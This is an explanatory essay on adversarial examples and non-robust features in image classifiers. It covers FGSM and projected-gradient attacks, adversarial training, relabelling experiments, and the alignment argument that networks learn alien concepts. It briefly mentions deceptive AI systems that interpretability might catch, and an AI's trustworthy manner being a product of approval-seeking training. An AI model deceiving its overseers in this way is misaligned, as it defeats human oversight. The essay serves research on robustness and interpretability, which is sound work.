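# Non-robust features as evidence that neural networks learn alien concepts

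## Adversarial examples, features and concepts

A non-robust feature is a pattern in data that helps a machine-learning model predict the right label, but that a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can wipe out or reverse. The term comes from research on image classifiers, where many such patterns seem to be invisible to people. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, treat reliance on these patterns as a sign that neural networks learn alien concepts, meaning that they divide up the world differently from people. The argument has four premises, which lead from what image classifiers detect to the concepts that far more capable systems will think with. Its key terms ("feature", "concept" and "alien") each have more than one meaning.

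### How a small change flips a classifier

An image classifier is a function from pictures to labels. Its input is a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel in each colour, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of about 150,000 numbers. The network combines these numbers through many layers, using many adjustable parameters, and outputs a probability for each class. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images.

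An attacker can run the same calculation on the pixels. As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, one holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image. The slopes now show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the loss go up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

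$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. The method is quick, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it does not look for the smallest change that would fool the network.

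Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They set $\varepsilon$ to .007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020) uses this case to introduce the subject to philosophers in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

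Changes this small matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every pixel value shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = .007$ and 150,000 pixel values, that is about a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are similar in size, it would typically move the score by only about three times the average weight. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

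Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and their results already showed the contrast with random noise. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Changes computed to mislead particular networks reduced those networks' accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

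An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it while people still see it as before. Software can search for inputs that raise the loss, but as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out, human viewers have to judge whether an altered picture of a panda still looks like a panda. The definition therefore includes a comparison with human vision before anyone draws a conclusion about how networks and people differ. Adversarial examples also don't seem to be limited to early networks, judging by the title of a recent paper, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

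### Budgets and adversarial training

Researchers quantify "slightly" with a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest change to an input that they allow, measured by a stated norm. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, which allows a large change in a few pixels or a small change in many. A budget means little without its norm and setting. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an $\varepsilon$ of .25, far more than for the panda, because nearly all MNIST pixels are ink or blank and people can easily read the altered digits.

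The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs perturbed to raise its error, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single problem with two parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

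In the formula, $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry per pixel value, and $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ keeps it within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed $\delta$ that makes the loss $L$ largest for a given image $x$ with correct label $y$. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the parameters $\theta$ that make this average worst-case loss smallest.

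Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step along the sign of the pixel gradient, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. Training then updates the network's parameters using the perturbed image and its original label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their MNIST network was more than 89% accurate. Resisting attacks reliably also required considerably larger networks than classifying ordinary images accurately.

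A standard network is trained in the ordinary way, and a robust network is trained to resist small perturbations. Robustness is always relative to a limit on the size of those perturbations. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to approximate the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and said that better measures of perceptual similarity had yet to be found.

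### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions at the centre of the debate come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper considers a task with two classes, such as cat and dog, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ for one and $-1$ for the other. A feature $f$ is any function from images to numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

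A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

It is robustly useful, or a robust feature, if the correlation survives when an adversary picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

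A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose first that a feature $f$ is $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, and that no allowed perturbation can shift it by more than 0.1. Its worst-case correlation with the label is 0.9, so it is robust. Now suppose a fainter pattern has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, but a perturbation can shift it by 0.5 on any image. The pattern carries information about the label on ordinary photographs, but under attack its correlation is $-0.2$, and a classifier that relied on it would do worse than if it had ignored it.

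*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that, for features that are weighted sums of pixels, robust usefulness exactly equals ordinary usefulness minus $\varepsilon$ times a measure of how easily perturbations change the feature's value. Whether such a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbations allowed, $\varepsilon$, and the norm used to measure them, as well as on the feature itself.

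Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote of features, and identify the features of a real network with the activations of its next-to-last layer. Ordinary training rewards features only for how well they predict the label. In their account, a tail or a pair of ears is therefore no more useful to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

The definition of a non-robust feature does not by itself show that such features are invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans, but neither condition in the definition mentions people, who enter only through the choice of perturbation budget. Goh found a case where being brittle does not imply being incomprehensible. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label can satisfy the definition, although all its predictive value comes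 from a pattern that people may be able to see. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this as a gap in their definition but answered that it does not affect their experiments, because networks they trained on deliberately relabelled images could not have succeeded if the features were all mixtures of this kind. That seems right, but it means that conclusions about human and machine vision depend on the experiments and cannot be drawn from the definition alone.

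An adversarial example also does not by itself reveal a non-robust feature. A network might be sensitive to a direction in pixel space that predicts nothing, for instance because of overfitting, and an attacker could exploit that too. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this kind of sensitivity from reliance on useful features. It allows that adversarial examples can be bugs, but argues that fixing the bugs would not remove all adversarial examples.

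### Feature, concept and ontology

In the sense just defined, even the brightness of the top-left pixel is a feature, whether or not any network uses it. Researchers who study the insides of networks use the word more narrowly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) apply it to properties of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that neurons or directions in a network's activations respond to. They admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give.

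A concept is what a system uses to sort things into a kind. It can draw on many features, and two systems can use different features for the same concept. For example, one birdwatcher may identify birds by song and another by plumage, and they may still agree about every bird. Showing that two systems respond to different features therefore does not by itself show that they have different concepts. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as that the two systems sort important cases differently, or that a concept consists of the features it draws on.

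Researchers began discussing adversarial examples in terms of concepts early on, but their claims differ in strength. To Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples suggested that classifiers were not learning the "true underlying concepts" at all, and had built a Potemkin village that works only on natural images. Mądry and colleagues wrote that models were not learning the underlying concepts "in a robust manner", which leaves open the possibility that they learn the right concepts imperfectly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry in terms of boundaries, saying that a network meant to recognise birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set" of images that excludes obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds.

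An ontology is the whole set of categories in which a person or system represents the world. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) gives as examples ontologies of atoms, of classical physics, and of everyday objects such as tables, chairs and people. A single agent can have several ontologies at once, as humans do. An odd concept of "panda" would be one entry in an ontology, and the rest could still match ours.

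### Three senses of "alien"

Calling a pattern alien may mean that people cannot perceive it, do not use it, or could not come to understand it. Even in ordinary cases, these do not always occur together.

Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in the eye, and Buckner points out that plumage that looks bland to us may look striking to them. People cannot see the contrast, but they understand well enough what it is and why a mating display might depend on it. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar reversal of perspective in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Human readers can easily follow its parable, in which a race called the Nets sorts small images by patterns with names like "Toogit" and "Gab" and cannot see why humans think that a "2" with a Gab added is still a "2".

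People can see some other patterns but disregard them. In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a network may learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs, though nobody thinks a green background is part of being a frog. It is less clear whether people would disregard the patterns they cannot see. They trivially do not use these patterns now, but they might if they could see them, perhaps through an augmented-reality headset. Buckner leaves that question open.

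The claim that humans could not understand a network's concepts is the strongest of the three and would worry alignment researchers most. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* asks whether an AI might think in ways "incommensurable" with ours, and compares the difficulty to that of a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500. That comparison is weaker than the full claim, because those people's descendants did learn electronics.

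Each sense of "alien" needs its own evidence. Showing people altered images can establish that they do not notice a pattern. Testing whether they would use it requires making it visible and seeing whether their judgements follow. Showing that they could not understand it requires trying to explain it, with instruments and time, and failing. One of the oldest examples in the field shows that people can understand a pattern they cannot recognise by eye. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, almost the simplest classifier there is, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it made 1.6% errors. The most damaging perturbation raised that to 99%. Printed as an image, the perturbation has no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s, but it is easy to explain because it follows directly from the signs of the model's weights, one for each pixel.

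## How alignment writers argue from non-robust features to alien concepts

In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, explained in a newsletter on alignment research why adversarial examples persist even when classifiers learn from large datasets. His answer was that "the features that models use are not the ones that humans use". That is a claim about features. Getting from there to alien concepts in the AI systems that worry alignment researchers takes four premises, and no single writer sets them all out:

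1. Networks rely on predictive patterns that people do not perceive.
2. These patterns belong to the data and are not faults of one network.
3. A network that relies on them has a different concept of the class from ours.
4. The same holds for more capable systems and for the concepts alignment depends on, such as harm or deception.

Conclusion: capable AI systems will have alien concepts of the very things that alignment depends on.

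Experiments on image classifiers can test premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 matters because engineers could hope to repair a fault in a particular network, which might make it sort images as people do. Premise 3 depends partly on what a concept is, so experiments alone may not settle it. Premise 4 is a forecast about other systems doing other tasks, so results from photographs of cats and dogs can support it only by analogy.

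### Shah accepts the finding but not the forecast

Shah was reviewing a debate in the online journal Distill, which had published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, along with their replies. He wrote "I buy this hypothesis" about the paper's account and gave two reasons. First, ordinary training rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, so it is unsurprising that networks learn fragile ones. Second, the account explains why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. The same changes should fool networks that have learned the same fragile patterns. Shah cited a result in the paper consistent with this, that the network designs that learned least from deliberately relabelled adversarial images were also fooled least often by other networks' adversarial examples.

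One of the six comments, by contrast, gave evidence that adversarial examples can also be bugs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a classifier rather than anything in the data. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset in which every useful feature of the best possible classifier is robust, and a typical network trained on it still had adversarial examples. Shah replied that the best possible classifier for that dataset would be right 90% of the time, whereas Nakkiran had trained the network to 99.9% accuracy, so it must have been fitting noise. He thought networks trained on large, varied sets of real data seldom overfit in this way, so bugs should become rarer. Since adversarial examples had not gone away, he attributed them to features. He called himself "more bullish on the original paper's claims than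 the authors themselves".

Shah's reply is an argument by elimination, but it rules out only overfitting, which Engstrom and colleagues count as one of several kinds of bug. Their list also includes effects of high dimensionality, which can leave ordinary images close to a classifier's decision boundary no matter how much data it was trained on, and Shah does not address those. His positive reasons, the transfer results and the relabelling experiments, give his conclusion more support.

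Another comment, by Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks, attributed the whole phenomenon to "superficial correlations" in the data. Shah agreed with the principle but preferred the name "fragile correlation", because the patterns are real and fail only when the kind of image changes. He also doubted that resistance to small pixel changes would make a network's features match ours, since he expected a network without one type of fragile feature to use another.

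Shah therefore argues for premises 1 and 2. He does not assert premise 3 in his commentary, because he does not discuss whether a network with different features has a different concept of "cat". The features he describes are alien mainly in the sense that people do not use them.

Shah rejects premise 4. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from 6 August 2019, the day that Distill published the debate, he attributed the unfamiliar features to narrow training. A system that only makes predictions about one narrow kind of data can use many patterns that people ignore because they are of little use elsewhere. People have settled on features that work across a wide range of situations. Shah expected that an AI system trained on a very wide range of tasks would settle on "broadly similar features to the ones that humans use", such as causality, three-dimensional space, agency,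 wanting and deception. He expected this to make stronger systems easier to interpret, and imagined a researcher finding a neuron that responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another.

Robert Long, one of the interviewers, asked why a powerful system would stop at human features and not go on to better ones. Shah thought it eventually would, but only after learning the human ones, and that notions like agency and deception would be too useful for it to drop quickly. He admitted that this last claim was "raw intuition". He also joked about image classifiers with a detector for "lemon tennis balls", which he called "a strange concept", so he may have accepted something like premise 3 for the networks of the time.

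In a later podcast, Shah predicted that adversarial examples for image classifiers would "mostly go away" with more data and bigger networks. In his newsletter, however, he had argued that they persist on large datasets because of the features networks use. The two views are compatible only if more data also changes which features are worth learning. His disagreement with anyone who accepts the full argument therefore depends on the effect of broader training. Someone who thinks networks will keep finding useful patterns that people miss, however varied their training, can accept everything in his commentary and still reach the conclusion he rejects.

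### What the original researchers claimed

Engstrom and colleagues were less confident in their account than Shah was. They allowed that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said that they did not blame the dataset alone. A dataset may contain a predictive but fragile pattern that only certain network designs can learn. This weakens premise 2 slightly, because although the pattern is in the data, whether a network comes to rely on it can depend on how engineers built the network.

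Ilyas and colleagues also gave a less mysterious account of how networks differ from people. They called adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because humans chose the notion of similarity between images that distinguishes non-robust features from robust ones. On this view, a network's features differ from ours because nothing in its training required it to learn ours.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore concluded that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process". A prior here is an assumption that researchers build into training instead of leaving the network to find it in the data. Adversarial training, for example, encodes the assumption that images a small distance apart belong to the same class. They worked out its effect in a simplified problem, where a classifier has to separate two overlapping clouds of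 points. Adversarial training left the estimated centres of the clouds unchanged but altered their estimated spread. This made the classifier less sensitive in some directions, even though those directions helped it classify ordinary points. The prior worked by making the classifier rely less on useful but fragile information, without giving it any new information about the classes.

The researchers did regard this as a problem of alignment with people. Engstrom and colleagues said their work focused on "human-alignment", by which they meant getting models to rely on the same patterns as people. A year later, Santurkar (2020), who co-wrote the paper, gave a tutorial called *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, which attributed much of the brittleness of models to their solving classification tasks "quite differently from humans". That is still a claim about method, and a network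 and a person could use different methods for the same concept, as the two birdwatchers do.

Alignment writers who conclude that networks have alien concepts therefore go beyond the original researchers in premise 3, which moves from a difference in features to a difference in concepts, and in premise 4, which extends that difference to other systems and subjects. The proposed remedy is also harder to apply to the cases in premise 4, because researchers can say roughly which pixel changes leave a picture of a cat looking the same, but nobody has an equally simple rule for which changes to a plan leave it equally honest.

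### Casper's case against relying on human intuition

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made more practical use of the finding in a 2023 essay on interpretability, the study of how networks' inner workings produce their outputs. He asked whether adversarial examples are bugs, meaning accidents of particular networks, or features, meaning signs of real patterns in the data. He went through seven pieces of evidence, which he called exhibits, and considered how a believer in each view would explain them.

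| Exhibit | Explanation if they are bugs | Explanation if they are features | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Methods that make networks more robust tend to make them more interpretable, and vice versa | Both improvements come from regularisation, which constrains what a network can learn | The fragile features are usually also the uninterpretable ones | Inconclusive |
| B. Adversarial examples transfer between networks | Networks trained for the same task pick up the same mistakes, like students of one teacher | Networks learn the same features | Inconclusive |
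| C. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images | It is a regulariser, and regularisers can cost accuracy | It stops networks from using helpful features | Inconclusive |
| D. Networks trained on adversarial images with seemingly wrong labels do well on ordinary images | Hard to find one | The altered images carry real features of the class on the label | Strong evidence for features |
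| E. Some specially made adversarial examples hardly transfer and teach other networks almost nothing | They prove that genuine bugs exist | They appear only when an attacker searches for them on purpose | Neither view is fully right, but some support for features |
| F. Networks that pack more features into a layer are easier to attack | The features interfere with one another | An attacker has more features to exploit | Moderate evidence for features |
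| G. A mathematical approximation of very wide networks yields useful but uninterpretable features from the dataset | Real networks may not use them | The features exist independently of any one network | Weak evidence for features |

Casper's one-line summary was "Definitively, they are features". He is more cautious in the body of the essay, where he puts the answer somewhere between bugs and features, though closer to features. He judges that three of his seven exhibits favour neither side, and he calls only exhibit D, the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, "strong". But his argument about interpretability needs only the claim that useful, non-robust and uninterpretable features exist and that networks learn them. One good experiment can do much to establish that, even if many adversarial examples turn out to be bugs.

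The verdict on Exhibit F, "moderate evidence," is the most open to dispute, and it seems too strong given Casper's exchange with a reader. The exhibit concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues had found that vulnerability to attack rose with a measure of how many features a network packed in. Casper doubted that superposition was the cause, for several reasons. The most important, he thought, was a separate finding that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones. He reasoned that narrow layers should pack their features more tightly, which ought to make them less robust. The reader objected that networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. The reader also thought superposition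 could plausibly explain why adversarial examples are both very common and bugs. Casper answered that a thin layer carrying the same information must carry more of it per neuron, but he conceded that much depends on how one defines superposition.

Researchers often try to interpret a network by finding out what a neuron responds to and giving it a familiar name, such as "curve" or "snout". If some of the network's accuracy comes from patterns that have no such name, these descriptions will leave part of its behaviour unexplained. Casper concluded that people who try to understand a non-robust network in this way "may never fully succeed". He recommended relying less on human-led efforts to interpret trained networks and more on building networks that are robust and interpretable from the start.

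Ilyas and colleagues had already drawn much the same conclusion. They wrote that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model. They also warned that forcing explanations to look sensible can hide patterns the model uses. An engineer who relied on such an explanation might approve a system while misunderstanding how it works.

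Casper argues at length for premise 2 and for the part of premise 1 about networks, but gives much less support for the part about people. Six of the exhibits are about how networks behave or what datasets contain. Only exhibit A depends on what people can make sense of, and Casper judged it inconclusive. He mostly takes it as evident that the patterns mean nothing to people. That is easy to believe after seeing a magnified perturbation, but it is an impression rather than a measured result.

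He does not need premise 3, because an engineer can fail to understand how a network recognises pandas even if the network's concept of a panda is the same as everyone else's. On premise 4, he qualifies the finding with "at least in the vision domain" but then draws lessons for interpretability in general, which he values partly as a way to catch deceptive AI systems. The essay gives no evidence that a language model's representation of deception depends on patterns like those in exhibit D.

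Casper accepts that people might fully explain what a network does, but doubts that they could do so through features they grasp intuitively. His sense of "alien" is therefore slightly weaker than "impossible for humans to understand." For example, people can explain the perturbation for handwritten 3s and 7s from the model's weights, but not by looking at it. It is less clear whether such explanations would still be manageable for a network with billions of weights, and Casper's pessimism about human-led interpretability seems most reasonable there.

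### Krueger on what a passed test tells us

David Scott Krueger used the phrase "alien concepts" in a 2026 blog post, written when he was publishing daily and aiming to write each post within two hours. Common Dreams describes him as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risk. Krueger said he wrote the post out of annoyance with "behaviorist arguments" that AI systems are more trustworthy than people because they behave better.

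In the post, Krueger argues that behaviour that would be good evidence of a person's trustworthiness is weaker evidence of an AI system's. One reason is that AI systems "seem to possess 'alien concepts'", and Krueger calls their vulnerability to adversarial inputs a "primary piece of evidence" for this. They are sensitive to different features of the data than people are, and these features may be imperceptible or seem incoherent to people. Krueger adds that the problem remains "even when AIs otherwise seem to grasp the concept quite well".

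Krueger applies this to the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States take to qualify as lawyers. We can infer more from a person's pass than from an AI system's. No exam can cover every case a lawyer will meet, so examiners have to infer from a candidate's answers how the candidate would handle other cases. With human candidates, they can rely on long experience of which abilities go together. Someone who can analyse a difficult contract in an exam will almost certainly notice when a client's contract is missing a page. Adversarial examples suggest that this kind of inference is unsafe for AI systems. An image classifier can score very well on thousands of test photographs and then mislabel a picture that no person would get wrong, and people generally can't predict which one.

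The post states premise 1 as a fact and does not discuss premise 2. It moves from different features to alien concepts (premise 3) without a separate argument, and it assumes premise 4 by referring to "AIs" in general. It uses "alien" both for patterns that people cannot perceive and for patterns that they perceive but cannot make sense of.

The point about exams holds despite most of these gaps, because it requires only that AI systems fail where people would not and that we cannot predict where. Bugs like those Nakkiran constructed would make an exam result as misleading as alien concepts would. Krueger's second argument does not depend on concepts. Developers train AI systems to imitate human language and win human approval, so a trustworthy manner is partly a product of training, whereas people often give themselves away when they lie.

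Defenders of testing can reply that developers can run an AI system through far more cases than any human candidate could sit, including cases an attacker has designed to cause failure, and that this makes up for some of the missing background knowledge. How much it makes up for depends on whether the tests include cases similar to the failures that matter. Krueger himself gives another reason to trust AI systems, which is that people can inspect the computations behind an output, "even if we struggle to understand them". If Casper is right about non-robust features, those computations will be hard to understand by intuition.

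A reader of the post raised the most direct objection to premise 3, which is that adversarial examples may come from differences in how networks and people process sensory input rather than from differences in their concepts. A colour-blind person, for example, may mistake an unripe strawberry for a ripe one by sight but can tell by tasting it that it is unripe, so they still have the ordinary concept of ripeness. The reader thought that a sensory difference might be fixable and was less likely to lead to misbehaviour in the limit, whereas a mismatch in ontologies could prove intractable. Krueger called this "a good point" and knew of no research on the question in that form.

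## Experiments that train networks on features people cannot see

To test whether a pattern helps a network, researchers can build a training set in which little else predicts the label, train a new network on it, and test that network on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues ran two such experiments. In one they tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training images, and in the other they made those patterns the only reliable guide to the label. These experiments and the debate that followed provide most of the evidence for premises 1 and 2, that networks rely on predictive patterns people do not perceive and that these patterns belong to the data.

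### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues began with a robust network, trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes to an image of up to 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1 here. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across them moves each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

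The network's features are again the activations of its next-to-last layer, written $g(x)$ for an image $x$. For each training image $x$ they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps, so that the network's activations for it came as close as possible to those for $x$:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The researchers gave the finished image $x_r$ the label of $x$. If $x$ shows a frog and the starting image shows a truck, the result goes into the new training set labeled as a frog, because the robust network responds to it much as it responds to the frog. Any traces of the truck do not help predict the label, because the researchers picked starting images without regard to class.

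As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network. These images tend to look like the starting image, so the "frog" in the example would still look like a truck to a person. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, budget 0.5 |
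|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust network produced a partly robust network, so changing the data alone can reduce fragility. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that no standard ingredient of training, such as the network's design or the method of updating its parameters, can be the only cause of that fragility, because the partly robust network had all of them. In the control experiment, a network that learned from pictures that mostly look mislabelled to people still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

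Training on the rebuilt images produced much less robustness than adversarial training did. Under attack with a budget of 0.25, a network trained on them was 77% accurate on its own training images, 62% accurate on unseen images rebuilt in the same way, and 48% accurate on ordinary photographs. Some of the loss in robustness therefore comes from overfitting, and some from the difference between rebuilt images and ordinary photographs.

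### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

The other experiment tests the fragile patterns more directly. It has four steps:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. With random labels, the target can be any class. With shifted labels, it is always the next class on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Perturb each image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make the network classify it as the target class.
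4. Replace the true label with the target class, and train a new network from scratch on the result.

To a person, the photographs in the new training set look mislabeled. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on this set, then tested them on unaltered photographs with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, the networks were 63.3% accurate after training on random labels and 43.7% accurate after training on shifted labels. On nine animal classes drawn from ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on a separate test set that other researchers had built to check CIFAR-10 results, scoring 55% with random labels and 44% with shifted ones.

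The perturbations had changed the original network's answers, so that network was sensitive to whatever they contained. The new network's accuracy shows that this content also predicts the true classes of unaltered photographs. These two findings correspond to the claims about networks and data in premises 1 and 2. The researchers relied on the altered images looking almost the same as the originals, and did not measure what people perceive.

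Shifted labels make a stricter test than random labels because of a problem that Gabriel Goh raised in another Distill comment, "Robust Feature Leakage". A perturbation aimed at "deer" might make a picture of a cat very slightly more deer-like in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that a perturbation can shift by about 0.1. With random labels, the feature's correlation with the assigned label is zero before the perturbation and about 0.1 afterwards. That correlation is weak, but nothing else visible in the pictures outweighs it, so a network could learn to recognise cats from it.

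With shifted labels and only two classes, every cat is labelled "dog". The feature's correlation with the assigned label is $-1$ before the perturbation and about $-0.9$ afterwards. A network that relied on this feature would associate it with the wrong class and misclassify the test photographs. Correct answers must therefore come from features that the perturbation reversed, which are non-robust by definition.

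Goh measured the leak and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy with random labels. A control by Ilyas and colleagues is consistent with this. When they used a robust network to make the perturbations, which should then contain few fragile patterns, training on random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy. Training on shifted labels gave only 5.8%, and the new network gave the shifted label for 65.5% of the test photographs. It had learned to call things that look like cats "deer", as a person would have from the same set. With perturbations from a standard network, the new network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label for only 16.2%.

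Other researchers have repeated the experiment, with varying results. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon obtained 46.8% and 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). Nakkiran tried only shifted labels and obtained 33.2% with an $\ell_2$ budget and 23.7% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Even the lowest of these is far above the near-zero score of a network that follows the visible content. How strongly networks favour the fragile patterns is less certain. In Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ version, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time, so it followed the visible content more often than the fragile patterns.

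An experiment without adversarial perturbations gives similar evidence. An image combines broad areas of light and dark with fine variation from one pixel to the next, called its high-frequency content. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer reported in a Distill comment that networks given only the high-frequency content still exceeded 50% accuracy, although the images look grey to people. Making these images involves no other network, so the result cannot come from leakage or copying. However, it shows only that networks can learn from this content when they have nothing else, not that networks trained on full photographs depend on it. The content is also not especially foreign to people, since turning up the contrast of such an image typically reveals edges and outlines.

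### Whether the new network just copies the old one

Eric Wallace, another of the commenters, suggested that the relabelling experiment was a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. Wallace compared it to reconstructing a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, which takes only its outputs on about $d+1$ random points, even if the points are meaningless. Perhaps the labels and perturbations likewise carry enough information about the old network for the new one to imitate it. Wallace supported this by training networks on other data with seemingly wrong labels. In one case, a network learned to read the handwritten digits of MNIST from the pictures of clothes in the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

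Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network could not be copying the old one's parameters, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. Deep networks are also much harder to reconstruct than linear classifiers, and other researchers had failed to recover one from its outputs on random noise. If Wallace meant that the new network acquires the old one's features, they agreed, since that was their own hypothesis. A new network that had copied only the old one's faults would do badly on ordinary photographs.

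This last point seems to me decisive for premise 2, because the true labels of the test photographs do not depend on either network.

But Wallace's experiments weaken the support for premise 1. People easily recognise the strokes that make up a digit, and a network learned about them from pictures of clothes. A network can therefore learn visible features from a training set that looks senseless. Using shifted labels instead of random ones largely rules this out.

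Later theoretical work explains how a perturbation can carry this information. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer that sorts images into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They assumed that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they barely overlap when one treats them as lists of numbers. An earlier theorem shows that, after long training, such a network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of $\langle S, z\rangle$, where

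$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\, y_n\, x_n$$

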